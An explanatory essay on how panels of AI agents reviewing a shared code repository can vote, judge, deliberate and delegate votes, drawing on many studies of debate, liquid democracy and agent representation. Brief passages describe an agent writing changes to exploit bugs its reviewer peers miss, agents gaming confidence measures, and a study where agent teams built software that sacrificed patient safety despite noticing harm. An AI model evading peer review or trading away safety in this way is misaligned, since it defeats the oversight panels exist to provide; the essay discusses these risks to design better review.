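Even an ideal panel often disagrees, though people may lose confidence in it when it does. Sasahara, Naito and Fujie (2026), in *A latent dimension of Condorcet's jury theorem for multiple AI advisers*, calculate that 20 independent advisers with 90% accuracy have at least two dissenters about 61% of the time, although their majority is almost always right. Five independent agents with 80% accuracy agree unanimously on only about a third of questions. If a panel like this almost never splits, its questions may be easy, or its members may be making the same errors.

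The margin of a vote is evidence of how likely the majority is to be right. Sasahara and colleagues consider 14 independent advisers that are each right 70% of the time. The advisers' majority is right with probability 0.94 before anyone sees the votes, but only 0.85 after a split of eight to six.

Unanimity can mislead when agents share errors mainly on bad changes. Li and Hai give a theoretical example with nine agents in which nine approvals are weaker evidence for a change than eight. Unanimous approval may mean that all nine agents wrongly approved a bad change, a possibility that a single dissent rules out.

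For code, running tests is often better than adding another reader. Shu (2026), in *Blind to the Pivotal Vote*, asked seven models whether 3,241 programs were correct, without letting them run the code. The majority vote was right 82.4% of the time. Running a fifth of each program's tests gave the right answer 87.6% of the time.

Shu also tried using the test result to replace one vote on the majority side. This can change the outcome only when the panel splits four to three, so the software needed to run the tests on only 16.2% of programs. Accuracy rose to 85.6%. In one such split, the program used a correct shortcut formula, but four of the seven models voted against it, including one that had worked out a mistaken formula of its own. The program passed the tests, which reversed the decision.

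This method cannot correct 370 of the panel's 569 errors, because the margin was too large for one replaced vote to change the result. Running the tests everywhere was more accurate than any version of the vote, so the repository should do that whenever tests take few resources to run and keep the panel for questions that tests don't cover. The comparison somewhat favours tests, because Shu defined a correct program as one that passes the full set of tests, whereas a real change can pass every test and still be wrong.

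### Rescuing a correct minority

Some factual questions, such as why a test has started failing, have many possible answers. One agent may find the real cause while most of the others agree on a plausible but wrong one. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (Manrique, Gutiérrez and colleagues, 2026) tested 15 models on 305 multiple-choice questions. At least one model was right on 98.4% of them, but the majority answer was right on 84.3%, below the best single model's 90.5%. When models got a question wrong, they picked the same wrong option 87% of the time.

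A language model acting as a judge can sometimes recover a correct answer that lost the vote. The judge reads the proposed answers with their reasons and ranks them without knowing how popular each one is. *Candidate supply and answer selection shape the value of LLM judging* (Ji, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports a test of this on 81,390 sets of eight answers to questions from five benchmarks. The most common answer was right 63.8% of the time, and the judge's first choice was right 69.0% of the time. Counting every answer but giving more weight to those the judge ranked higher raised accuracy to between 70.8% and 71.0%.

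Suppose eight agents explain the failing test. Three name the real cause, and five blame the same wrong file. A judge ranks the three correct explanations first, second and fourth. If the weights are 8² for first place, 7² for second and so on down to 1², the real cause gets 64 + 49 + 25 = 138 points and the wrong file gets 66. The real cause wins, although it would have lost a plain vote five to three.

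The judge helped most when correct answers existed but were outnumbered. When more than about five-eighths, but not all, of a model's answers to a question were correct, choosing the judge's favourite instead of the most common answer reduced accuracy by 3.2 percentage points. The advantage of judging also shrank as the sets of answers grew, from 13.5 points with two answers to no clear gain with sixteen.

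The judge was least reliable on questions where correct answers were rarest, which is where the group most needed it. On those questions, it ranked wrong answers above right ones more often than not. Its reliability also depended on the task and on which model had written the answers. Ji and colleagues therefore recommend measuring a judge on answers from the same agents and the same kind of task. In the repository, a judge that works well on A's and B's explanations may do poorly on C's.

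### Setting up a panel for the repository

The nine agents make a poor panel because they run on only two language models. Suppose errors have a correlation of 0.9 between agents on the same model and 0.4 between the others. The average over all 36 pairs is 0.65, so the nine agents are equivalent to 9/(1 + 8 × 0.65), or about 1.45, independent votes. If a change needs six approvals, agents running on the model that A and B share can provide all six, so a single blind spot in that model can let a bad change be merged.

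A better panel takes some preparation:

1. **Measure errors on known cases.** Kohli's estimates became stable with about 200 to 300 labelled items. At thirty changes a week, the repository produces that many in seven to ten weeks, although it also has to find out which changes were really good. If few of them were bad, the companies can plant faults in working code and confirm that tests fail, as Li and Hai did. Each agent votes alone, before any discussion, and software records how often it approves good changes, how often it approves bad ones and which agents err together.

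2. **Choose the members.** The designer can start with the most accurate agent and add another only if the larger panel does better on cases set aside for checking. An agent on a third model may well be worth more than the next four copies of A1. If one agent does as well as any panel, the companies should use that agent for the factual question, provided that they all trust its operator.

3. **Set the threshold.** The companies first agree on the relative cost of the two mistakes and estimate how many incoming changes are bad. They can then calculate the loss for every possible threshold from the recorded votes, which already contain the agents' shared errors. The set-aside cases show whether the best threshold also works on changes that nobody used to choose it. A change to the login code may need a stricter threshold than a change to a help page.

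4. **Recheck when a model changes.** If company C moves its agents to the model that A and B use, every agent may become more accurate while the panel as a whole gets worse. The companies should rerun the known cases after any such change, and add recent ones so that agents can't simply remember the answers. They should also look at merged changes that later failed. Planted faults and honest mistakes say little about how the panel handles an agent that has learned which bugs the others miss and writes its changes accordingly.

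## Deciding when agents should deliberate

A panel whose members vote separately can't use a fact that only one of them knows. Suppose B3 alone knows that a customer's old reports depend on the file format A1 wants to replace. The other eight agents can examine the rewrite carefully and still approve it. Discussion would help here, but it takes computing time and can make the agents' votes less independent.

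Deliberation can serve four functions:

- It pools information, as when B3 mentions the old reports.
- It exposes errors, as when C2 points out that A1's test never runs the new code.
- It changes preferences, as when company A's agents drop a feature after learning that it would double everyone's testing time.
- It leaves reasons that somebody can check later, for example if company C appeals.

Letting discussion change agents' preferences needs care when the agents work for rivals. The simulated legislators described earlier tended to vote for whichever side they had heard from. In the repository, discussion should change C1's beliefs about a proposal but not its preferences, which company C sets.

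### Why debate may not improve the average answer

In multi-agent debate, several agents answer the same question, read one another's answers and answer again. After a few rounds, software takes the most common answer. *Debate or Vote* (Choi, Zhu and Li, 2025) examines how much of the benefit comes from the debate and how much from having several answers to count.

In the model, an agent holds a weight for each possible answer, and its belief in an answer is that answer's share of the total weight. When it hears a peer's answer, it adds 1 to that answer's weight. Suppose agent C1 has a weight of 6 on the right answer and 4 on the wrong one, so its belief in the right answer is 0.6. It then hears a peer that is right with probability 0.6.

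- If the peer is right, C1's belief rises to 7/11, or about 0.64.
- If the peer is wrong, it falls to 6/11, or about 0.55.

The expected belief is 0.6 × 7/11 + 0.4 × 6/11 = 6.6/11 = 0.6, the same as before. This holds in every later round too, so the sequence of beliefs is a martingale. A single debate may move C1 toward the truth or away from it, but on average debate brings C1 no closer.

Discussion can make a group's vote less accurate even when each agent remains as accurate as before. Five independent agents that are each right 60% of the time produce a correct majority about 68% of the time. If the five always agree after discussion, and each is still right 60% of the time, the majority is also right only 60% of the time.

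The result assumes that an agent's peers are, on average, as likely to be right as the agent itself. If C1 hears a peer who is right with probability 0.8, its expected belief rises from 0.6 to about 0.62. But if that peer holds weights of 8 and 2 and listens to C1 in return, the peer's expected belief falls from 0.8 to about 0.78, and their average stays at 0.7. Choi and colleagues prove a related result for groups of unequal agents.

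The model also assumes that agents only count answers. If B3 names a failing test, C1 can run it, so a correct claim moves C1 more than a false one. *Demystifying Multi-Agent Debate* (2026) proves that expected belief rises when agents give more weight to confident peers, provided that more confident peers are more often right. For example, if C1 counts a right answer twice because the peer sounds sure, and a wrong one once, its expected belief rises from 0.6 to about 0.62. *Learning from Self-Debate* (2026) gets a similar rise by training agents to criticise answers well.

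Choi and colleagues tested debate among five agents on seven benchmarks, including arithmetic, medical questions and common-sense reasoning. The table shows average accuracy.

| Method | Qwen2.5-7B | Llama 3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|
| One agent | 72.1% | 62.0% |
| Majority vote without debate | 76.9% | 72.4% |
| Best form of debate | 73.8% | 69.9% |
| Worst form of debate | 65.5% | 56.7% |

The worst form of debate had a central agent combine everyone's answers in each round. Debate reduced accuracy most in arithmetic. Qwen agents were right 99% of the time when they voted without talking, 76% after two rounds of reading all the other agents' answers, and 67% after three. With a larger Qwen model, voting matched or slightly beat debate on both benchmarks tested. But debate beat voting by 84% to 82% on medical questions when the agents had different expert roles.

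Choi and colleagues also changed the debate so that agents sometimes adopted the previous round's majority answer. This brought Qwen's accuracy back to about 76%, still slightly below that of a plain vote.

### How agents influence one another

An agent may change its answer after a debate simply because it had a second chance to think. *Not All Flips Are Conformity* (2026) therefore also asks each agent again without showing it any peers' answers, and compares these changes with those made after seeing them. In *Who Convinced Whom?*, Batra, Thukral and colleagues (2026) used a similar control on 2,400 questions about knowledge, moral judgement and safety. Three copies of a model either debated or reconsidered alone for the same number of rounds.

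Batra and colleagues also interrupted agents just after they had read their peers' messages and made them answer at once. When Qwen3.5-9B agents changed their answer during debate, the forced answer already matched the eventual one 65% of the time, compared with 22% when agents reconsidered alone. Two other models showed the same pattern, though it was weaker in one. Much of the reasoning that an agent writes after reading its peers' messages therefore seems to justify a change it has already made.

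Debate improved on the initial majority vote by about one percentage point in two of the three models, and the gain in the third was too small to be sure of. But it also raised the rate of unanimous wrong answers by 3.1 to 7.4 percentage points compared with having each agent reconsider alone. In longer debates, three agents' votes together were worth little more than one independent vote.

Agents also gave more weight to a peer with a good stated track record than to one with an impressive professional title. That is sensible up to a point, but it could lead every agent in the repository to follow B2 when B2 is wrong. *Minority Sentinel* (2026) notes that debate can expose an error or suppress a correct minority, and that existing methods can't distinguish the two cases.

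Discussion can make checking less reliable. Laddha, Pradhan and Srivastava (2026), in *SLMJury*, had three small models judge whether a solution was correct, then criticise one another's verdicts for up to five rounds. Debate lowered accuracy in every configuration they tested.

### Voting or talking until the agents agree

A group of agents that deliberates also needs a way to end the discussion. Under a voting protocol, agents discuss and then choose among the proposed answers. Under a consensus protocol, they revise an answer until enough of them accept it. In *Voting or Consensus?*, Kaesberg, Becker and colleagues (2025) compared four voting and three consensus protocols, using three Llama 3 8B agents with different expert roles.

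Consensus scored 2.8 points higher than voting on average on tests of knowledge, but voting scored 13.2 points higher on tests of reasoning. I'd be careful about treating this as a general rule.

Almost all of the reasoning advantage came from two of the three benchmarks, reading comprehension and murder mysteries. The protocols were nearly tied on the third. Groups that voted also talked for 3.4 rounds on average, against 1.4 for groups that sought consensus, so longer discussion may explain part of the difference.

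Approval voting failed to produce a decision in 59% of cases because the agents approved nearly everything. A related thesis, *Decision Protocols in Multi-Agent Large Language Model Conversations* (Kaesberg, 2024), added a protocol in which one agent judges the proposals and decides. Like voting, this protocol suited logical tasks better than knowledge tasks.

Newer results don't fit the division between knowledge and reasoning. *L-MAD* (Nguyen, Nguyen et al., 2026) asked groups of three agents whether articles of Japanese law supported a given statement.

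| Model | One agent, plain question | Consensus | Voting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-30B | 80.9% | 88.5% | 84.8% |
| Qwen3-32B | 89.2% | 88.6% | 85.2% |
| Qwen3-8B | 81.6% | 87.2% | 89.4% |
| Llama 3.1-8B | 71.9% | 64.5% | 68.5% |

Consensus beat voting on the two larger models and lost on the two smaller ones. A single agent beat both on two of the four models. Each year's test had only 73 to 109 questions, and some results varied by several points between runs, so the smaller differences are weak evidence. The companies would do better to compare protocols on their own past decisions than to adopt either rule.

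The two studies agree more closely about the length of discussion. Kaesberg and colleagues found that accuracy on one reasoning benchmark tended to fall slightly as agents talked for more rounds before voting, despite a jump at the tenth round. Nguyen and colleagues found that it declined over one to five rounds with Qwen3-8B. Adding agents helped a little in both studies. Kaesberg and colleagues also improved performance by up to 3.3% by having every agent draft an answer before reading the others', and by up to 7.4% with a method that limited communication while the agents improved their answers.

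### When each agent holds different facts

In most of these experiments, all the agents had the same information, but discussion is much more valuable when they have different information. *Systematic Failures in Collective Reasoning under Distributed Information in Multi-Agent LLMs* (Li, Naito and Shirado, 2025) introduces 65 tasks in which the facts known to every agent suggest a wrong answer, and the agents can find the right one only by combining what each knows privately.

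In one task, four agents choose where to send people in an emergency: up a hill, through a tunnel to a town, or across a bridge to a city. They all know that the town and the city are ready to receive people and that a mudslide has blocked the hill's walking trails. One agent also knows that the river is just below the bridge, and another that a dam is about to release water. The other two know that a supply truck was heading for the tunnel and that a fire has blocked it. The right choice is the hill, but no agent has enough information to see this alone.

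Across 15 models, groups of agents chose correctly 30.1% of the time after discussion, while a single agent with all the facts did so 80.7% of the time. Human groups also did worse on the three tasks where people were tested, choosing correctly 38.5% of the time after discussion, compared with 60.4% for people who had all the facts from the start.

To find the cause, Li and colleagues varied how groups of GPT-4.1 agents shared information on 18 tasks. Without any intervention, the groups were right 3.7% of the time. Accuracy rose to 24.1% when a secretary agent summarised the discussion after each round, and to 92.6% when each agent had to reveal everything it knew in its first message. The agents could evidently use the facts once they had them, but they tended to agree on an answer before anyone had mentioned the decisive ones.

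Longer discussions and larger groups did not always help. On three tasks, GPT-4.1 groups did best with fifteen rounds and worse with twenty. Discussion raised accuracy by about 35 points in groups of three and by less than one point in groups of seven, although the larger groups had different tasks. Adding one agent instructed to disagree raised GPT-4.1's accuracy from 23% to 49% but cut Gemini 2.5 Flash's from 89% to 31%. A dissenting agent is therefore worth testing on the repository's own models before relying on it.

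Full disclosure may be impossible among rivals, since company B might not let B3 name its customer. A lighter protocol did nearly as well. For two rounds, each agent shared one or two relevant facts and gave one reason why the leading answer might be wrong. Each agent then summarised the strongest evidence and the remaining doubts, and voted. GPT-4.1's accuracy on the 18 tasks rose from 3.7% to 80.0%, and two Gemini models improved to more than 70%.

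Software can also direct the discussion. *Consilience* (Babu, Kaur and colleagues, 2026) uses a controller that tracks how uncertain the agents are, how much they disagree and whether the latest message added anything new. When confidence is high but new evidence is scarce, the controller prompts the agent that disagrees most with the group to raise a challenge. When messages become repetitive, it prompts the agent that has spoken least to add a new fact. On the 65 tasks, a controller with simple fixed rules averaged 83% accuracy across 12 models, compared with 26% when agents spoke in a fixed order. It also did slightly better than controllers that used a language model or a trained network to choose the next step.

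These gains may be smaller in a repository, because the tasks were designed to make the shared facts misleading and the controller used extra computing to try out possible next steps before choosing one. But the most useful action, calling on agents that had said little, was also one of the simplest.

### A protocol that records dissent

Discussion can also leave a record for anyone who later questions the decision. Prakash (2026), in *From Debate to Deliberation*, proposes a protocol in which every message carries one of 14 labels, such as "propose", "challenge", "ground" (tie a point to evidence) or "update" (revise one's own position). Software rejects messages that don't fit the format. Four agents have different roles: one defines the problem, one looks for options, one attacks them and one combines the results. After somebody sets the question, the criteria and the limits, the discussion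 has eight steps:

1. Each agent privately submits its proposals, concerns and level of confidence.
2. The system merges duplicates and reduces the proposals to at most five options.
3. Agents support or challenge each option with evidence. A new option may enter only before a cutoff, and only if it is clearly different and has evidence behind it.
4. Agents revise, combine or drop options until no more than three remain.
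5. They score these against the criteria, and the system weights the scores by confidence and strength of evidence.
6. The system checks whether one option has a clear lead or enough support, or whether no serious objection remains. If none of these holds, the agents return to step 3, within a limit of two rounds.
7. If they still haven't settled the matter, a fixed series of rules picks the winner.
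8. The system records the decision, the reasons, the unresolved objections, a minority report, the next actions and the conditions for reopening the question.

Suppose the repository adopts A1's new file format despite C2's concern that it will fail on very large files. The minority report would record C2's argument, and the decision would reopen if the format did fail on such files.

Prakash tested the protocol on 45 tasks with agents running on Gemini 2.5 Flash. Another language model scored the results from 1 to 10. The cost of running a model depends largely on how many tokens, or pieces of text, it reads and writes.

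| Method | All 45 tasks | Five tasks with scattered information | Five routine tasks | Average tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One agent | 8.84 | 9.25 | 7.88 | 3,809 |
| Separate answers, with a judge choosing the best | 8.78 | 9.30 | 8.86 | 31,987 |
| Unstructured debate | 7.75 | 9.03 | 8.58 | 9,458 |
| Labelled deliberation | 8.24 | 9.56 | 5.39 | 237,565 |

The protocol used about 62 times as many tokens as a single agent and produced worse results overall. It scored highest on tasks with scattered information, but there were only five such tasks. On routine tasks, the agents invented disagreements about questions with clear answers. About half of all discussions ended with the forced choice in step 7.

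The tests also don't show which parts of the protocol are useful. Removing the roles, the labels or the procedure for reaching a decision left the average score unchanged or slightly higher. The single agent listed more risks and objections than the four deliberating agents did. The final record is probably the part most worth copying, and the repository could add one to an ordinary vote with little extra work.

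Such a record should contain things others can check, like a failing test, a line of code or the text of a licence. An agent's account of why it changed its mind is less useful, because agents in Batra and colleagues' experiments often seemed to decide first and write their reasons afterwards.

### When everyone sees a problem and nobody fixes it

Even a good discussion may not lead anyone to act. *Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues, 2026) compared single agents with teams of a manager and eight programmers. In one task, the agents built software to decide which hospital patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The software was supposed to catch at least 95% of cases and keep the average cost below $1,000 per patient, but it couldn't do both.

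Teams usually sacrificed more safety than single agents did. With Anthropic's Mythos Preview model, the team's software had a sepsis detection rate 59 percentage points lower than the single agent's. The same model's gap was only 3 points on a second task, recommending news articles while avoiding misinformation. A team's behaviour on one task is therefore a poor guide to its behaviour on another.

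Srinivasan and colleagues tried many remedies. A group chat helped somewhat on the sepsis task with two models, but didn't help reliably across both tasks. Having agents review one another's work didn't reliably close the gap, even with instructions to look for safety problems in the whole system. Telling every programmer that it was personally responsible for safety didn't reliably close it either.

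The most reliable remedy combined a document in which the manager set out the safety requirements with one named programmer who was responsible for the safety of the whole system and had the power to change any file. Naming a programmer without the document often helped, but less consistently.

To understand why, Srinivasan and colleagues had a language model read the agents' transcripts and record whether any agent had tested the complete system, noticed harm and tried to fix it. On the sepsis task, these three behaviours accounted for 84% of the difference between single agents and teams. Team members often stayed within their assigned parts, even after seeing a problem. On the news task, the three behaviours consistently explained part of the gap in only one model.

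All the agents in the experiment ran on Claude models and worked towards a shared goal. In the repository, companies B and C would be unlikely to let A1 rewrite their code for safety reasons. They would more easily accept a lead that can only stop a merge and demand a test, but it might also work less well. The gap remained in the experiment when programmers had to pass safety concerns to the manager, which had no tools for editing files.

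### An order of work

For the repository, the best starting point seems to be a private ballot, a short exchange and then a second private ballot. Suppose the nine agents need to find out why last night's release tests failed. Each agent first works alone and submits its answer, its confidence and one or two facts that the others may not know. Software keeps all nine submissions sealed until the last one arrives. If running a test can settle the question, the agents run it and skip the exchange and second ballot.

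When agents hold different facts, they may all start with the same wrong answer, so the software should circulate the facts even after a unanimous first ballot. It should start a debate only if the agents disagree or a new fact casts doubt on their answer. *Efficient Multi-Agent Reasoning via Confidence-Guided Adaptive Debate* (2026) makes a related case for debating only where correction is likely.

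During the exchange, each agent can add a fact and give one reason against the leading explanation. Software calls first on the agents that have said least and hides their names and past records, so that the others judge the evidence. One designated agent is responsible for testing the complete system and following up any problem the others report. Two rounds are a reasonable initial limit, because Li and colleagues' two-round exchange worked far better than much longer free discussions.

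The agents then vote again in private. Software keeps both sets of ballots, along with any dissent and the conditions for reopening the decision. If several agents changed their answers even though nobody added a new fact or found an error, the first ballot is probably better evidence, because the agents cast it independently. If the agents are still divided after two rounds, the vote stands and the discussion ends.

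## Letting one agent vote or speak for others

If all nine agents study all thirty changes proposed in a week, they carry out 270 reviews, which use computing hours from the same budget as the tests. An agent that is busy, or knows little about a change, could instead let another agent vote or speak in its place. This saves work and can improve decisions, but it can also expose the whole group to one agent's mistakes.

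### How votes travel

Liquid democracy lets each voter either vote directly or delegate its vote to another voter. Delegations are transitive, meaning an agent can pass on votes it has received. Suppose the nine agents are judging whether a change is safe. If C3 delegates to C2 and C2 delegates to B1, then B1 casts three votes.

*Delegations as Adaptive Representation Patterns* (Grossi and Nitsche, 2026) explains how the voting platform LiquidFeedback handles delegation. A voter can name one delegate for everything, another for a subject area and another for a single issue, and the most specific choice applies. C3 could name C2 for most matters and B1 for the login code. C3 can cancel its delegation to C2, for example if it no longer trusts C2. It can also vote directly, which only suspends the delegation, so C2 still votes for C3 next time.

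Delegations form a cycle if C3 delegates to C2, C2 to C1, and C1 back to C3. If no agent in the cycle votes directly, the group loses all three votes. In LiquidFeedback, the first of them to vote directly breaks the cycle and casts the other two votes as well, unless their owners also vote. *Resilient Liquid Democracy* (Li and Pournaras, 2026) lets each voter rank several delegates and add a fallback ballot, which counts only if all the delegates fail. But delegating saves an agent less work if it also fills in a fallback ballot, because it still has to form an opinion.

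Agents might also keep switching delegates in response to one another. *The Convergence of Iterative Delegations in Liquid Democracy in a Social Network* (Escoffier, Gilbert and Pass-Lanneau, 2019) shows that this switching may never stop, even when a stable set of delegations exists. Programs can switch very quickly, so the repository should freeze all delegations some time before each vote and let agents override them only by voting directly.

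### When delegation helps and when it hurts

Suppose B1 judges changes correctly 80% of the time and the other eight agents 60% of the time, all independently. If everyone votes, the majority is right 78% of the time. If everyone delegates to B1, the group does slightly better, at 80%. But if there are 100 other agents who are each right 60% of the time, the majority of all 101 is right about 98% of the time, in line with the jury theorem, while delegating to B1 would still give 80%.

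In the group of nine, partial delegation beats both extremes:

| Votes that B1 casts | Agents voting for themselves | Group is right |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8 | 78.0% |
| 2 | 7 | 80.7% |
| 3 | 6 | 81.4% |
| 4 | 5 | 80.7% |
| 5 or more | 4 or fewer | 80.0% |

With five votes out of nine, B1 decides alone.

These figures depend heavily on the agents making their mistakes independently. If the other eight agents always made the same mistakes, their majority would be right only 60% of the time, and delegating to B1 would add 20 percentage points. Delegation therefore looks more attractive for agents that share a model than for independent people, if the agents can tell who judges best.

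Kahng, Mackenzie and Procaccia (2021), in *Liquid Democracy*, asked whether any delegation rule can promise to do at least as well as direct voting. In their model, each voter *i* has a competence *p*ᵢ, which is the probability that it votes correctly. It approves another voter *j* if it knows *j* and *p*ⱼ ≥ *p*ᵢ + α, where α is a fixed positive number. Voters delegate only to voters they approve, so every delegation goes to a better judge. A rule is local if each voter's choice depends only on whom it knows and which of them it approves, with no central program coordinating the choices. The gain from a rule is

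P(right decision with delegation) − P(right decision with direct voting).

Kahng and colleagues wanted a rule with two modest properties:

- **Positive gain:** for every large enough number of voters, there is some group in which the gain exceeds a fixed positive amount.
- **Do no harm:** as groups grow, the worst possible loss shrinks to zero.

"Liquid Democracy: An Algorithmic Perspective" studies local rules, under which voters decide whether to delegate based only on what they know about the voters they are connected to. It proves that no such rule can improve on direct voting in some large groups without making others noticeably less accurate. In its simplest example, one voter is right 80% of the time, and the others are each right two-thirds of the time and know only the best voter. If they all delegate to that voter, the group is right 80% of the time, however large it is. If everyone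 votes instead, the group's accuracy approaches 100% as it grows.

The proof also covers local rules that refuse to delegate when only one candidate is available. Any local rule that sometimes helps must make some voter delegate with positive probability, say a voter that knows *m* others and approves *k* of them. Kahng and colleagues build a huge group in which many voters are in exactly this situation and all approve the same *k* agents. Those agents collect so many votes that the group errs whenever all *k* of them err, although direct voting would almost certainly have succeeded. No voter can detect the problem, because each sees only the agents it knows.

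The theorem rules out a guarantee against harm, but the harm can be small. If three agents collect the votes and each is independently right 80% of the time, all three are wrong only 0.8% of the time. A designer still has to work out how large the harm would be in a particular group.

A central program can avoid the problem by limiting how many votes anyone may hold. Kahng and colleagues proved that such a program has both properties if no voter is almost always right or almost always wrong and the limit grows very slowly with the size of the group. The repository can easily run such a program because it needs software to count the votes anyway.

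*In Defense of Fluid Democracy* (Halpern, Halpern and colleagues, 2021) argues for delegation without a central limit. In its model, any voter can delegate to any other. In one version, all voters are equally likely to delegate, and they choose delegates at random but somewhat prefer competent ones. In another, less competent voters delegate more often and choose delegates completely at random. The group still improves, because votes move away from its weakest members. In both versions, the largest number of votes that anyone holds very probably grows only logarithmically with the group's size. Delegation then satisfies both properties with high probability, even when every vote caught in a cycle counts as wrong.

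This defence works only if voters choose different delegates. People who have heard of different experts may do that, but nine agents that read the same list of track records could easily all choose B1, much as the sixteen agents described earlier all chose the larger server.

Both models also assume that voters err independently. *Liquid democracy under vote correlation* (Gilbert, Schmid and colleagues, 2026) drops this assumption by letting one public signal, such as a security report, affect everyone after the delegations are fixed. Suppose the report is equally likely to be accurate or misleading. In a large group, four-fifths of the voters ignore it and are right 60% of the time. The rest rely on it, so they are right 95% of the time if it is accurate and 30% if it is misleading, or 62.5% on average.

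If everyone votes, the average voter is right more than half the time in both cases, so the majority of a large group is almost always right. If the first group delegates to the second because the second has higher average accuracy, the majority is almost always wrong when the report is misleading, and its overall accuracy falls from nearly 100% to about 50%.

The safest remedy that Gilbert and colleagues propose is to delegate only to voters that are better in both cases. This may leave few candidates, so they also study a looser rule that accepts a delegate who is better in one case and only slightly worse in the other. The looser rule can guarantee better decisions only with separate limits on how votes concentrate. They assume that voters already know who is better in which case. With human voters, this would be hard to find out, but the companies can rerun each agent on old changes,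 once with accurate comments in the code and once with misleading ones.

### Giving away part of a vote

Propagational proxy voting lets a voter keep part of its vote and pass on the rest. Sakai, Song and Larson (2026), in *When Does Delegation Beat Majority?*, used it to combine repeated answers from one language model to multiple-choice questions. The method has five steps:

1. The model answers a question 128 times. Software divides the answers into 16 groups of eight and treats each group as one voter, whose choice is its most common answer.
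2. Software measures how much the eight answers in a group vary. The measure, a scaled entropy *H*, is 0 if all eight agree and about 1 if they are as mixed as possible.
3. The group keeps a share 1 − *H* of its vote for its own choice.
4. It divides the remaining share *H* among other groups, giving more to those whose written reasoning resembles its own.
5. Each group splits the votes it receives in the same proportions, and this repeats until every vote has ended up on an answer. The answer with the most votes wins.

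Suppose A1 and B1 want to accept a change and C1 wants to reject it. A1 keeps 0.4 of its vote and passes 0.6 to B1. B1 keeps half of its own vote and half of what it receives, and passes the rest to C1, which keeps everything. A1's vote ends up as 0.7 for accepting and 0.3 for rejecting. B1's vote splits evenly, and C1's goes entirely to rejecting. The change fails by 1.8 votes to 1.2, although two of the three agents wanted to accept it.

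On MMLU-Pro, a test with 12,032 questions in 14 subjects, a majority vote of the 16 groups was right 40.7% of the time, and propagational proxy voting was right 42.2% of the time. At least one group chose the right answer on only 44.7% of questions, so proxy voting achieved more than a third of the possible improvement over majority voting.

The whole gain came from deciding how much of its vote each group should keep. Giving extra weight to groups that seemed more reliable didn't help, and made results worse in 11 of the 25 versions Sakai and colleagues tried.

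All the voters were samples of one small model, Qwen3-1.7B. They had the same training and nothing at stake, so the test is weak evidence about agents with different knowledge or different owners. It does suggest measuring an agent's confidence by asking it the same question several times and seeing whether the answer changes. The model's own estimates of whether it was correct were slightly worse than chance at telling right answers from wrong ones. But rivals could game the repeated questions too. If company A removes the randomness from A1's answers, A1 will look completely confident even when it is wrong.

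### How much power one agent can collect

Delegation has already concentrated voting power among people. A linguistics professor in the German Pirate Party collected so many delegations on the LiquidFeedback platform that the professor's "vote was like a decree", according to a *Der Spiegel* article quoted by Kahng and colleagues. They also cite research on the platform finding that members with many delegated votes generally used them reasonably.

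Li and Pournaras argue that public delegations worsen the concentration of votes, because voters tend to choose delegates who already look popular. They therefore encrypt the delegations until the count. In simulated elections, based on real voting data, in which the most popular delegates failed to vote, their full method reduced the share of lost votes from 26% to 3%. For software agents, a popular delegate is also a popular model, and Li and Pournaras warn that one model's failure or bias would affect every vote that passes through it. If the repository limits how many votes one agent may hold, it should probably also limit how many each model and each company may hold.

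Delegation also allows forms of control and bribery that direct voting doesn't (*Controlling Delegations in Liquid Democracy*, 2024). In the repository, company B may not even need a bribe. It could wait until B1 holds several votes from company C's agents and then rewrite B1's instructions.

Grossi, Nitsche and colleagues (2026), in *Power in Liquid Democracy*, are less worried. They argue that counting every delegation exaggerates a delegate's power, because voters can suspend a delegation at any time by voting directly. If each voter leaves its delegation in force with probability *p*, a vote that needs *d* steps to reach a delegate arrives with probability *p*ᵈ. An agent at the end of a long chain can therefore expect to hold

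1 + *p* + *p*² + *p*³ + …

votes, which never exceeds 1/(1 − *p*). If voters delegate half the time, even an endless chain gives the last agent an expected total of at most two votes, including its own.

The limit applies to chains. If *n* − 1 voters all delegate directly to one agent, that agent can expect 1 + (*n* − 1)*p* votes, and this total grows with the group. It also matters how often agents vote directly, as these figures for nine agents show:

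| Pattern of delegations | Expected votes if *p* = 0.5 | Expected votes if *p* = 0.95 |
|---|---|---|
| One chain of nine agents | 2.0 | 7.4 |
| Eight agents delegate directly to the ninth | 5.0 | 8.6 |

A busy person may still vote directly on an issue that seems important, but an agent with a standing instruction to delegate may never do so unless its operator tells it when to reconsider. The argument is therefore convincing for long chains of attentive voters but much weaker for nine programs that delegate by default to the same agent.

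### Agents that represent people

The agents in the repository speak for companies, but researchers have also tested agents that speak for individual people. Anthis, Burke and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling public input on AI policy with pluralistic agents*, had 746 people in the United States divide budgets among priorities for AI safety. On privacy, for instance, the four priorities included limits on government surveillance and consent for the use of personal data. Each person tried three procedures in random order:

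- **Direct discussion:** the person discussed the budget with four AI agents that played other members of the public.
- **Representation:** an agent interviewed the person and then took part in such a discussion in the person's place.
- **Single AI:** one model interviewed the person and wrote the budget alone, also using four interviews with simulated people.

On a scale from 1 to 10, participants gave direct discussion an average of 7.6, representation 6.9 and the single AI 6.1. By these ratings, representation closed about half of the gap between the single AI and direct discussion. It closed 68% of the gap in a longer questionnaire about satisfaction, and 82% for the fairness of the procedure, where the remaining difference was too small to be statistically clear.

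Most people preferred to take part themselves, but that meant talking to AI agents, so the study can't show how representation compares with a meeting of people. When Anthis and colleagues asked participants to compare it with a discussion among humans, opinions split evenly. Participants generally thought their agents had represented them accurately, though one felt that the agent "was steamrolled". People changed their own budgets slightly more after direct discussion, by an average of 15.4 percentage points, compared with 13.9 after representation.

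In a separate experiment, Anthis and colleagues studied what gives a representative influence. They ran 5,947 discussions in which agents represented simulated people, and randomly varied the agents' instructions, speaking order and underlying models. They measured an agent's influence by how close the final budget came to what its simulated person wanted. Agents had more influence if their instructions told them to write longer messages, be less cooperative or state their wishes in numbers, though exaggerated numbers helped less than honest ones. Agents that spoke later or ran on Claude Opus 5 also had more influence.

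If company A learns this, it will tell its agents to write at length and refuse to compromise. Operators may like the result, because participants with less cooperative agents were more likely to prefer representation to direct discussion. The repository can counter some of this with equal word limits and a random speaking order. Stubbornness is harder to regulate, since company C may have a good reason to insist that a change would break its product. Anthis and colleagues suggest giving each agent a fixed number of turns to use when it likes, but haven't tested this.

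Agents could also represent people continuously. *Habermolt* (Low, Duys and colleagues, 2026) describes a public website where an agent interviews its user, keeps notes and then joins debates while the user is away. In each debate, the agent writes an opinion for its user, ranks proposed group statements and may propose one of its own. A voting rule based on pairwise comparisons picks the winning statement. Users can correct anything their agents have written, and a weekly email shows them the contribution that seems most likely to misrepresent them.

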